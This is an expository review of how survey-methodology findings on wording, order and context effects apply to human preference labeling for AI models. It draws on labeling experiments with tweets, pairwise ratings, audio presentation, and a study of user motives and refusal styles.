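Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with North Korea or another suitable country in place of the communist countries. Silber and colleagues point out that the effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in only 36% of the samples, but very clear when all the samples were combined. Many of the samples had only about 100 people, so a real effect of ten or fifteen points would often have gone undetected.

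This is the survey result that most resembles a topic effect. People were nominally judging a policy on journalists, but many reacted to communism. Seeing a second case alongside the first gave them another way to judge. Showing raters two responses side by side may do something similar by drawing their attention to the differences between the responses. But the result can't establish this, because the reporters questions paired two different subjects, while a pairwise comparison offers two responses to the same subject.

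The evidence from questions about happiness is much weaker. Norman Bradburn reported that fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall just after answering a question about their marriage. The usual explanation is that they took the general question to be about everything except their marriage, which they had already covered. But Smith found that on the General Social Survey, asking about marriage first made people *more* likely to say they were very happy overall. Most of the increase came from people with very happy marriages. Of these, 56% called themselves very happy overall when the marriage question came first, compared with 48% when it came second.

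In a 1991 study of 100 people, Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai found that answers about satisfaction with one's relationship and with life as a whole had a correlation of 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. This suggested that the earlier question brought the relationship to mind, and people then used it to judge their lives. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a replication project, repeated the test with 7,460 people and found correlations of 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. Other tasks had often come before these questions and could have interfered, but among the 470 people who answered them before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. The original difference was probably a fluke, or at least much too large.

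### Pulled toward the context or pushed away

Psychologists call it *assimilation* when context shifts a judgment toward the context and *contrast* when it shifts the judgment away. A mild day can seem warmer after a forecast of warm weather and colder after a forecast of a heat wave.

Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed the *inclusion/exclusion model* in 1992 to explain when assimilation occurs and when contrast does. To judge something, people need an idea of the thing and an idea of a standard to compare it with. Information that has just come to mind can become part of either. If people include it in their idea of the thing, the result is assimilation. If they exclude it, it can become part of the standard, and the result is contrast. Schwarz and Bless tested this by reminding some people of a politician involved in a scandal. These people then rated politicians in general as less trustworthy,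 since the scandalous one belongs to that group. But they rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy. One politician can't be part of another, so the scandalous one served as a low standard for comparison.

How vividly people think about the context can also affect their judgments. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a study in which people recalled good or bad events from their past and then rated their present lives. Those who recalled good events gave lower ratings than those who recalled bad ones, a contrast effect. When people recalled the events vividly and in detail, the pattern reversed, apparently because the memories affected their mood.

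Contrast with a standard also explains why people can find the less expensive of two gifts more generous. In *Many Labs 2*, some participants imagined receiving an expensive scarf, and others imagined receiving a coat that was cheap for a coat but cost more than the scarf. They rated the giver's generosity at 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat on a scale from 0 to 6, because they judged each gift against others of its kind. A rater who scores one response at a time may also use a different standard for each kind of prompt. They may score a decent letter to the driver below a routine letter about a boiler because they expect a letter about a death to be excellent.

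### An answer as a sample

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering a question into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve beliefs and feelings that seem relevant, combine these into a judgment, and choose one of the available answers. Context can interfere at each stage. At the retrieval stage, people don't search their memories thoroughly, especially when they are bored or in a hurry. They retrieve only a sample, which is most likely to include whatever is easiest to remember.

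In one of Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiments, some people answered four questions about women's rights and others answered four about traditional values, scattered among unrelated questions. The first group later supported legal abortion more than the second, and a third group, who had answered neutral questions, fell in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that this should happen only to people with mixed views, because someone whose beliefs all point the same way will draw on a similar sample of those beliefs every time.

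Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter for labels. Suppose a rater draws three considerations about a response at random and goes with the majority. If half of the rater's considerations favor the response, the verdict is favorable 50% of the time. Now suppose the prompt makes each unfavorable consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each favorable one. The chance that any one draw is favorable falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance of a favorable verdict falls to 26%. For a rater with nine favorable considerations out of ten, the same prompt lowers the chance of a favorable verdict only from 97% to 91%, and it has no effect on a rater with no unfavorable considerations.

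People sometimes correct for context when they notice it. Good weather raises people's mood and with it their reported satisfaction with life. In a 1983 study by Schwarz and Gerald Clore, the effect disappeared when interviewers first asked about the weather. People can also overcorrect. Support for welfare spending fell when Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about it right after a block of questions on the government's duty to provide hospitals, roads and other services.

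### A vile request and a mediocre response

In preference labeling, the prompt is the context and the response is the item people judge. Suppose a user asks for a message that will humiliate a former girlfriend, and the model writes two weak, slightly unkind sentences. Suppose also that raters would give writing of this quality a 4 out of 7 on a neutral subject.

If the rater's disgust at the request spreads to the response, assimilation might lower the score to 3. If the rater instead compares the response with the request, the response may seem restrained, and contrast might raise the score to 5. If either shift were the same for every response, it would cancel out when responses are compared with each other.

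But the inclusion/exclusion model gives a reason to expect different shifts for different responses. When a response complies with an ugly request and repeats its language, raters can easily group the two together, while a refusal is easier to see as separate from the request. If both responses would otherwise score 4, the compliant one could fall to 3 while the refusal rises to 5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the refusal would then win 88% of comparisons instead of half.

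Few people would object to a refusal winning here, and raters without this bias might well choose it too. But many people would think the model should write the letter to the driver, so the same mechanism would give a refusal an unearned advantage there. The vividness result suggests that a detailed account of the death would be more likely to lower scores by worsening raters' mood, while a brief mention might serve more as a standard of comparison.

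If Asch is right, scores will change because raters understand the response differently. You could check this by asking them what the response means before asking how good it is. The results for the Monetary Control Bill suggest that these changes should be largest for vague responses. Four stock sentences about loss and healing can be read as tactful or callous, so the prompt can affect how raters interpret them more than it can for a specific draft.

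Belief sampling implies that raters with mixed feelings about a response should be the most affected by the prompt and the least consistent when they judge the same pair twice. If Holleman is right and the prompt affects only how people use the rating scale, ratings of individual responses will change but their ranking will not.

### Is a rater like a survey respondent?

Survey questions differ from rating tasks mainly because they usually ask about general issues, while a rater has one or two actual texts to read. Someone asked about "welfare" has to picture what it means, whereas Marcus can see that only one letter mentions the brother. Context effects are often strongest when people are unsure what they are judging, so raters should be less vulnerable to them, especially when one response is plainly better.

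Context can still affect people's judgments when they have the full text in view, as when the name attached to the sentence about rebellion changed how much they agreed with it. In an experiment in *Many Labs 2*, participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty and then learned that the student had been told which side to argue. They still inferred the student's own opinion from the essay, placing writers of the favorable essay at 10.98 and writers of the opposing essay at 4.45 on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (for it). Raters who know that a user demanded a defense of something cruel might similarly hold the content against the model that wrote it. However, the essays differed, so this experiment shows that people underrate an assignment's influence on a writer, not that context changes how they judge the same text.

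The quality raters are asked to judge can also be vague, even when the text is clear. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect larger context effects when a judgment has many parts and no clear criteria. "Overall helpfulness" fits this description well, and Anthropic's crowdworkers largely had to decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Context should have much less effect on a question about whether a letter mentions the brother. Working more slowly and clearly labeling every point on a scale may also reduce context effects, though Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that more thought can sometimes increase them if the context keeps prompting the same kind of thoughts.

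Raters also can't ignore the context. Weather has no bearing on whether your life is going well, so people can set it aside once they notice its influence. But a rater who set aside the prompt couldn't tell a good letter to the driver from a good letter about a boiler. At most, you could ask raters to use the facts in the prompt and discount how those facts make them feel, which is much harder than ignoring the weather.

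Several effects that depended on a stray association failed to replicate in large replication projects. Klein and colleagues found that photos containing an American flag didn't make people more conservative, and that a faint picture of money behind a questionnaire didn't make them more supportive of the social system. In *Many Labs 2*, people gave nearly the same sales forecast for a phone called the P97 as for one called the P17. The forbid/allow gap, the reporters effect and the effect of a quotation's author all replicated, and in each of these the change in wording or context affects what the question means or which rule applies. These experiments are a small and unrepresentative selection, but they suggest that a prompt is more likely to change labels by altering how raters understand the response than by putting them in a bad mood.

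### What a split ballot cannot show

Rugg's experiment showed that the verb matters, but not whether 54% or 75% was closer to what Americans thought about speeches against democracy. Deciding that would require evidence besides the two sets of answers. Strack and Schwarz contrast surveys with psychological tests on this point. A tester who wants to measure extraversion doesn't need people to know what extraversion is, because the test's value depends on how well its scores relate to a separate criterion. A survey usually relies on people to look inward and report what they think, so there may be no criterion to check their answers against. Holleman found that "allow" questions are less uniform measures, which is a reason to prefer "forbid", but a question can get very uniform answers and still measure the wrong thing.

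A split ballot compares averages, so it can also miss changes that go in opposite directions. On the General Social Survey, Smith found that changing the order of questions about taxes and government spending shifted answers about taxes by about 7 points one way among the people most opposed to spending, and by 10 to 25 points the other way among everyone else. Only about 90 of the people most opposed to spending were asked the questions in each order, so the 7-point shift could easily be due to chance. Still, if an upsetting prompt produced assimilation in half of the raters and contrast in the other half, their average score could stay the same.

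A result from one pair of wordings is weak evidence about others. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to use several versions of the content before generalizing. The effect of a wording can also differ between countries. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found that asking whether a speaker against religion should have "the freedom to speak", instead of being "allowed to speak", raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber and colleagues tested this on 23,370 people in 11 countries, and the word "freedom" made a difference in only five, including the United States. They think it has an effect where people especially value freedom. Raters' reactions to a prompt about a death, a religion or a politician could vary between countries in the same way.

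Rugg could swap two verbs that were supposed to mean the same thing, so any gap between the answers needed explaining. In labeling, though, changing the subject of a prompt usually changes what a good response would be. If raters give a draft a 3 with one prompt and a 5 with another, a split ballot can show that the prompt caused the difference, but not whether the draft deserved a 3 both times, a 5 both times, or the rating it got each time.

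## Do wording and order change the labels that raters give?

In most studies that directly tested the effect of wording and order, changing them changed raters' labels, by one to twenty percentage points. Most of the studies used tweets, comments or photographs, and only a few used responses from an AI model.

If a new version of a form makes raters score the careful letter to the driver a point lower, they may be judging something else, such as the decision to contact the driver at all, instead of the draft. They may also be judging the same draft by a stricter standard, or answering more carelessly. A stricter standard doesn't change the gap between two drafts' scores if it lowers both equally, but careless answers shrink the gap, and judging something other than the drafts can reverse it.

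### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment very close to a split ballot. They recruited 917 American crowdworkers and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a labeling task. Each worker read up to 50 tweets and marked whether each one contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then labeled the same 3,000 tweets. Three people in each group labeled each tweet.

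| Version of the task | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

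The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers would expect this, because people who can tick several boxes at once often tick the first one that fits and move on. In the last two versions, each category got fewer labels when workers reached it on their second pass. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. If tired workers had clicked at random, the share of tweets labeled hate speech would have risen toward 50%, but it fell. Workers seem to have leaned toward "no", either because they made less effort or because their standard had risen. Nothing suggests that they were judging something other than the tweet.

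Question order more plausibly changed what raters were judging in an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarize. Workers who answered the hate speech question first marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 39.3% for those who answered it after the question about offensive language. Someone who hasn't yet had another way to object to a crude tweet may call it hate speech, while someone who has already called it offensive may reserve "hate speech" for something worse. Smith proposed the same kind of narrowing for the question about a married woman's abortion. If this is right, the two groups read the same tweets but understood "hate speech" differently.

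These effects aren't consistent, however. In the 2023 experiment, the same change of order shifted the share labeled as hate speech by only 1.4 points. The effect of the single screen reversed for offensive language. Beck's workers marked more tweets as offensive on one screen (40.0%) than on two (33.8% or 35.4%).

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on each group's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model gets right. It ranged from 77.2% with the single-screen labels to 80.2% with the best of the others for offensive language, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The test labels came from all five groups, four of which had split the task, which seems to put the model trained on single-screen labels at a slight disadvantage.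 But that model did worst on offensive language even when tested on single-screen labels, which suggests that those labels were also noisier.

The five groups' majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 between pairs of groups. The models trained on those labels agreed with each other more, at 0.75 to 0.84, so training seems to have averaged out some of the disagreement. How much of the disagreement between groups came from the screens is unclear, because no two groups used the same screen, and three new people using an identical one would also have disagreed with the first three on some tweets.

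A tweet label is like a rating of a single text. If a layout made workers slightly harsher on every text, it could change which texts fall above a cutoff, but not which of two texts workers prefer.

### What the rater saw just before

Labels also drift over a session. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reports a 2024 finding by Beck and colleagues that people were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive if it appeared later in the task. The study's design couldn't show why. Workers might have become tired and made less effort, or they might have read so many insults that their standard changed and the next one seemed mild.

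In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn studied three crowdsourced datasets and found that the label a person gives one item affects the chance that they give the next item the same label. In rating tasks, a poor item can also raise the next score or lower it. Survey researchers call the first a contrast effect and the second an assimilation effect, and both can occur in the same dataset.

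*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. This is only one person's impression, but it clearly describes a contrast effect, in which earlier texts change the standard a rater applies to later ones.

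In preference labeling, a rater who has just read five prompts about deaths might score the letter to the driver differently from one who has just read five about boilers. If both drafts appear together, much of that difference should cancel. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items in random order so that no one sequence affects every rater, although the effect itself remains. Random order doesn't remove the influence of the woman's own story, because the rater always reads it immediately before her letter.

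### Noticing a feature and finding a violation

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether people who apply a rule reach the same answer as people who only describe the facts. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a set of rules for an online forum. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

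For each set of rules, two groups of crowdworkers judged 2,000 photographs or comments, with 20 people from each group judging each item. One group never saw the rule. They said yes or no to each of the three features, and the researchers recorded a violation whenever a person said yes to any of them. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

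Asking people to describe features should give the same result as asking them to apply the rule, but more items counted as violations when people described features. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. It was widest for the items that people disagreed about most, and 63% of such meals got significantly different verdicts from the two groups. For 11 of the 12 features, people applying the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

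Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the rule changed the feature labels by making people picture a different situation, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. They told a third group what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, and then asked only about the features. This group still gave significantly different answers from the group with the rule. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the feature labels. Asking about the features before or after the verdict didn't matter either, nor did asking whether the item complied with the rule rather than broke it.

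Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. On this account, they judge the same object but need to be more certain before they say "violation". If a false accusation seems as bad as a missed violation, a person should say "violation" whenever that is more likely than not. If it seems three times as bad, they should say it only when they are at least 75% sure.

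That seems the best explanation, although the two groups also answered in different formats. If each feature has a 10% chance of a mistaken yes, raters who answer three separate questions will label 27% of harmless items as violations (1 − 0.9³), while a single question about the rule doesn't add up errors in this way. People also tend to tick fewer items in a list than they would say yes to if asked about each one separately, which could explain some of the difference in the features.

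Models trained on the feature labels also predicted too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as they would have if the researchers had added 20 to 40% label noise or removed 50 to 95% of the data.

This result is a reason to be careful with checklists when collecting preference labels. A form could ask whether the letter to the driver mentions the brother, whether it makes a clear request and whether it contains a reproach. The combined answers may not match what the same raters would say if asked whether the letter is good. But the effect could be smaller than in the experiment, because comments, the only texts that people judged, showed one of the smaller gaps, and a rater who rejects an AI model's draft isn't accusing anybody. Safety labels may be more affected, since they often depend on whether something breaks a policy.

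### One response at a time, or two

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared two formats for rating real AI responses. They used 720 prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset, each with two responses. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course did the labeling, with two assigned to each prompt. Both scored each response by itself from 1 to 5. At another time, both saw the two responses together, chose one or neither, and rated how much better their choice was. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left it undefined.

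Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that pairs give more reliable labels than single ratings, though developers often prefer pairs because they expect this. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for pairs, measured by a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more.

A topic effect could inflate agreement between single ratings. Two raters who both scored like Dana would agree perfectly without either knowing which draft was better. But Dsouza and Kovatchev also worked out which response each person preferred by subtracting one of that person's single ratings from the other. This removes any topic effect. Agreement on the preferred response was then 0.38 for single ratings and 0.40 for pairs, so the two formats were still about even. Agreement is only a rough guide to the quality of ratings, because two people can agree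 on the worse response.

Individual labels did change with the format. The same person favored the same response in both formats only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in at least one format, and outright reversals made up 12% of cases. People also tended to disagree about different prompts in each format, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may be measuring different things.

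The format may change the standard raters apply, or even the object they judge. But the experiment can't rule out that raters are simply inconsistent, because nobody used the same format twice. Two people who both compared pairs gave the same answer 59% of the time, almost exactly as often as one person's answers matched across formats. If people who repeated the pairwise task also matched their own answers only 60% of the time, there would be no reason to attribute the mismatches to the format.

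### Experiments on comparing AI responses

Very few experiments have tested whether the instructions or the wording of the question change how people compare a language model's responses. In 2024 Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether clearer wording improves labels of any kind. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) varies the question, but its participants judge an agent's paths in a simulated delivery task, not a language model's responses.

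In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read responses or hear a synthetic voice read them aloud. The 94 Americans in the final sample each rated pairs of responses to about 20 of 100 prompts, on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Each response got about nine ratings in each medium. Although the words were identical, readers and listeners favored the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

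Part of this disagreement is noise, because many pairs were close and two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some of them. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues looked only at prompts with a wider gap between the responses. But their statistical model also showed that the medium's effect on preferences varied across prompts by more than chance would explain. The medium did not favor one side overall.

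The raters' comments and scores suggest that listeners and readers applied different standards. Listeners used words like "user" and "help" more often in their explanations, while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Both groups gave longer responses higher scores, but the effect was larger among readers. A difference like this can change which response raters prefer. Broukhim and colleagues had screened out offensive and distressing content, so their results don't show whether a death or an insult in the prompt would have a similar effect.

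In both media, raters also scored whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Developers can balance this out by varying the order. Scores didn't drift over the 20 prompts, even though raters worked faster toward the end. That stability is more encouraging than the results with tweets.

What raters do before they start can also affect their scores. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how to use raters' lived experience, compared 60 people who went through an elicitation procedure with 44 controls. The elicitation group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their ratings of the same item varied more. Harm ratings rose by 0.28 among people with lived experience and by 0.40 among people without it, so the procedure probably did more than bring back relevant memories. The higher average suggests that raters changed their standard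 or paid closer attention to harm. The greater variation might be noise, or real differences that don't show up in the ordinary task.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people each chose between two AI responses on 20 trials. On four of these, the study then presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not report 91% of the swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

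The figure probably overstates how often people missed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. Some people's explanations fit the response they had originally chosen. The swap came after the choice, so it couldn't have changed the label. The experiment is evidence that many preferences are weak and easily replaced, which makes labels noisy, but it doesn't show that anyone judged the prompt instead of the response. It also makes written reasons less useful for finding out what a rater was judging, since people can sincerely explain a choice they never made.

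### Is labeling a kind of survey?

Eckman and colleagues argue that collecting labels is similar enough to running a survey that developers should borrow survey methods. Labelers and survey respondents go through the same stages, from interpreting a question to choosing an answer, and can put too little effort into any of them. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labelers judge something outside themselves, often hundreds of times in a row. But they consider preference labels more like survey answers than most other labels are, because choosing the more helpful response means giving an opinion, and wording and order affect survey answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

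A course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, lists design rules from survey research. Questions should avoid ambiguous or leading words and ask about one thing at a time. Definitions should appear on the screen instead of behind a link, and rating scales should stay the same throughout. The text should require at most a tenth-grade reading level, and designers should test the form on a few people first.

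Real labeling forms break some of these rules. Eckman and colleagues point out that the form for InstructGPT put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-up text, which survey respondents often don't open. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick the response that was more helpful *and* honest, which leaves no clear answer when one response is more helpful and the other more honest. A rater who finds the second draft to the driver kinder but less truthful has to decide for themselves whether helpfulness or honesty matters more, and the upsetting subject may well influence that decision.

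The rules that the course calls tested were mostly tested on surveys. For labels, the best evidence is on splitting questions across screens and on the order of items. Some evidence also suggests that labelers rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. In another experiment, Beck and colleagues gave half of the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. This suggests that few people will use the option to avoid work, but also that raters like Dana may not use it to admit that they haven't really judged the drafts.

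The survey approach also has a more formal version. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a label as

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true value of item j, βⱼ is error that comes from the item being difficult or ambiguous, ρᵢ is rater i's stable tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. An extended version allows the true value to differ between raters. When they applied their framework to a dataset in which several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate, they found evidence of every component.

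Having the same person label the same item twice helps to separate a passing mood from a stable tendency. The comparison of single ratings and pairs had no such repeats. But in preference labeling, the item is a prompt and a response together. If most raters score every letter about a death three points lower, the formula includes those three points in the item terms, along with the effect of the draft's quality. More raters and repeats would estimate that total more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

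## When the scenario and the response are varied separately, which one moves the ratings?

The ratings depend mostly on the response. In the most direct test, the type of response explained about 22% of the variance in how appropriate raters found the response, while the user's motive explained less than 0.1%. But the motive did change how much raters preferred one type of response to another, which can affect training even when labels only compare responses to the same prompt.

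### The same question with two motives

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each neutral question two possible motives, one benign and one malicious. For example, a user who asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time is either a humorist putting together a coffee-table book or someone who wants to turn the jokes against certain groups. Another user asks how vaccines work, either for a medical student's assignment or for a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful. The researchers kept only questions whose two motives were clear to at least five of six human annotators.

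Each question came with five ready-made responses:

- A direct refusal declines and stops there.
- An explained refusal gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers something related.
- Partial compliance never says no, but stays vague and general.
- Full compliance answers the question.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all five responses from the question alone, so the wording was the same whatever the participant's motive. As in a split ballot, any difference between groups in the scores for the same response must come from the motive or from who happened to be in each group.

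The 480 American participants each played the user in eight exchanges, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. For one group, the chatbot fully answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other group it did the reverse. Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one each of the four other response types, which the study counts as refusals. After each exchange, participants answered ten questions on 7-point scales, including how helpful and ethically appropriate the response was.

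### Two meanings of "alignment"

In the paper's most prominent result, a response's "alignment" with expectations mattered far more to the ratings than the motive did. Alignment explained 73% of the variance in satisfaction, 68% in helpfulness and 37% in ethical appropriateness. The motive explained 2% of the variance in helpfulness and almost none in the other two.

In this analysis, participants reported alignment themselves, marking from 1 to 7 how well the response matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. They rated their satisfaction in the same survey. Someone who is pleased with an answer will tend to say that it met expectations, so the 73% partly measures how consistent each person's answers are. The shares also overlap, with the four predictors adding up to 128% for satisfaction.

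This analysis may also understate the effect of the motive, because it controls for how far the rater thought the chatbot *should* have complied. If a malicious motive lowers the score of a full answer by convincing raters that the chatbot should have refused, holding that opinion constant will hide most of the effect.

A second analysis, of ethical appropriateness, avoids these problems because it uses only factors that the study's design set:

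| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Type of response | 21.9% |
| Whether the chatbot refused malicious or benign requests | 1.3% |
| Category of subject | 0.5% |
| Motive | 0.04% |

Zheng and colleagues also call the second factor "alignment", so the word refers both to an opinion that explains 37% of the variance and to an experimental condition that explains 1.3%.

In this fairer comparison, the response still affects ratings much more than the scenario does. Direct refusals scored 2.4 points below full answers, and partial compliance scored 0.6 below. The main effect of the motive, which counts as a topic effect here, was 0.07 points and could easily be due to chance.

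The study comes closest to testing whether participants reacted to the subject itself by comparing scores across categories of subject. Average scores for dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy differed by no more than 0.3 points. This comparison is rough because participants chose their own topics within each category and all saw the categories in the same order.

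### How a motive can matter without moving the average

In a third analysis, the researchers tested whether the effect of each response type depended on the motive. They concluded that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign motives did.

Their own coefficients mostly point the other way. The third analysis includes the motive, the type of response, the combination of the two, and the assigned alignment condition. But the motive and whether the chatbot refused together determine the condition. When one predictor is an exact combination of the others, the software can divide a single effect among them in infinitely many ways, so the separate coefficients mean little and only their sums can be interpreted.

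For the appropriateness of a direct refusal, a malicious motive adds 0.33 points by itself and 0.11 in combination with the refusal. It also removes a penalty of 0.64 that applies when the chatbot refuses a benign request. The total is a gain of 1.08 points. Doing the same for every response, and assuming two groups of equal size, gives roughly these average scores for appropriateness:

| Response | Benign motive | Malicious motive | Change |
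|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | +1.1 |

Raters thought it more appropriate to refuse a malicious user than a benign one. When the user was malicious, satisfaction was about 0.7 points higher for direct refusals and 0.3 lower for full answers. The paper's description does fit partial compliance, which people found slightly less appropriate and less helpful when their motive was malicious.

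The motive had almost no main effect because it moved the ratings of full answers and refusals in opposite directions. Under a malicious motive, full answers lost 0.3 points and refusals gained 0.45 on average. Each made up half of the ratings, so the two changes nearly cancel when averaged, leaving the 0.07 points in the second analysis.

The study found that topic had a negligible effect on ratings, but there was a clear interaction between motive and response. Motive changed the gaps between responses but not their order. Full compliance scored about 3 points higher than direct refusal under a benign motive and 1.7 points higher under a malicious one. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, full compliance would win 95% of comparisons with direct refusal in the first case and 84% in the second.

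Each group saw the chatbot refuse requests with only one kind of motive, so the apparent interaction could instead reflect a general difference between the groups. People whose chatbot refused only malicious requests may have found it sensible and scored all its responses a little higher, including its full answers.

Some of the motive's effect on the ratings also reflects good judgment by the raters. Full answers scored about 5.7 for helpfulness when the motive was benign and 5.1 when it was malicious. Raters were asked how well the response served the stated motive, and an accurate account of how vaccines work is more useful to a medical student than to someone writing a speech against them.

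### What the experiment leaves open

The study varied users' motives much more than the topics of their questions. The questions were deliberately mild, and a good answer about balanced diets or action films does little harm, whoever receives it. This probably helps explain why full compliance with a malicious user still scored 5.8 out of 7. No participant read about a death, and the study has no equivalent of the letter to the driver.

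Participants were also role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in character. Someone told to imagine planning a fraud may not feel much about it, whereas Dana reacted to what looked like a real person's loss. Participants also judged responses to a request that was supposedly their own, while Ruth was judging a stranger's request, and people may be stricter about what a chatbot should do for strangers.

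Each participant also scored one response at a time, which makes the small main effect more informative, because disgust at a vile request could have lowered all the scores and didn't. It would be wrong to extend this finding to requests that are upsetting in themselves, since these requests were not.

### Reward models reordered the responses

The researchers then gave the same material to five published reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. Each scored all five responses to every question with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious motive.

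On the neutral questions, most of the six favored full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. The human raters showed a much weaker interaction between motive and response type, since their gap between full answers and refusals narrowed but never reversed.

The reward models agreed less on a second set of 440 questions, which look harmful but are harmless in some contexts. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Of the types of refusal, people liked partial compliance best, but the reward models often scored it lowest. The researchers also tested nine language models, which rarely used partial compliance, especially for malicious requests.

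The experiment does not establish that reward models are more sensitive to the scenario than the people they are supposed to imitate, because no human rater judged the responses as an outsider. The participants imagined that they wanted the answer, while reward models often learn from people who judge other users' requests, sometimes under safety guidelines that favor refusing. The labels behind these reward models could contain the same interaction.

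### Fifty thousand votes on shared conversations

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger project that uses real conversations instead of assigned roles. People in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models side by side. They choose the subject, and every message they send goes to both models. After at least three turns, they pick the better model or declare a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

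Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyzes 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from a run that ended in June 2026. Prolific predicted the winner correctly about 66% of the time using features of the two conversations, such as length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an AI model. Guessing would get 50%. Sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that mostly reflects its meaning, got 59%. Prolific says this is because embeddings capture what people discussed rather than how well the model handled it.

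Both models received the same messages, so the subject alone can't favor either of them. The result is therefore not quite a direct test of whether the topic or the response matters more. A predictor given only the subject would be right half the time, even if subjects had enormous effects on how people felt. To reach 59%, the predictor using the embeddings must have picked up some difference between the two sets of responses, or learned that certain kinds of response do better on certain subjects.

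For the same reason, the votes don't measure ratings given to one response at a time, which would include any dislike of the subject. The analysis also leaves out ties, so it may exclude a rater like Dana, who finds neither of two drafts better.

The votes do show that response effects are real and fairly broad. After controlling for each model's overall strength, Prolific found that responses won more often when they did more to achieve the user's goal and, to a lesser extent, when they were more flattering, but not when they were longer. Attempts to raise prediction accuracy above 66% failed. In one attempt, an AI model studied people's choices and proposed features that seemed to explain them. Prolific then scored the conversations for those features without revealing the winner, and predictions got 1.4 points worse.

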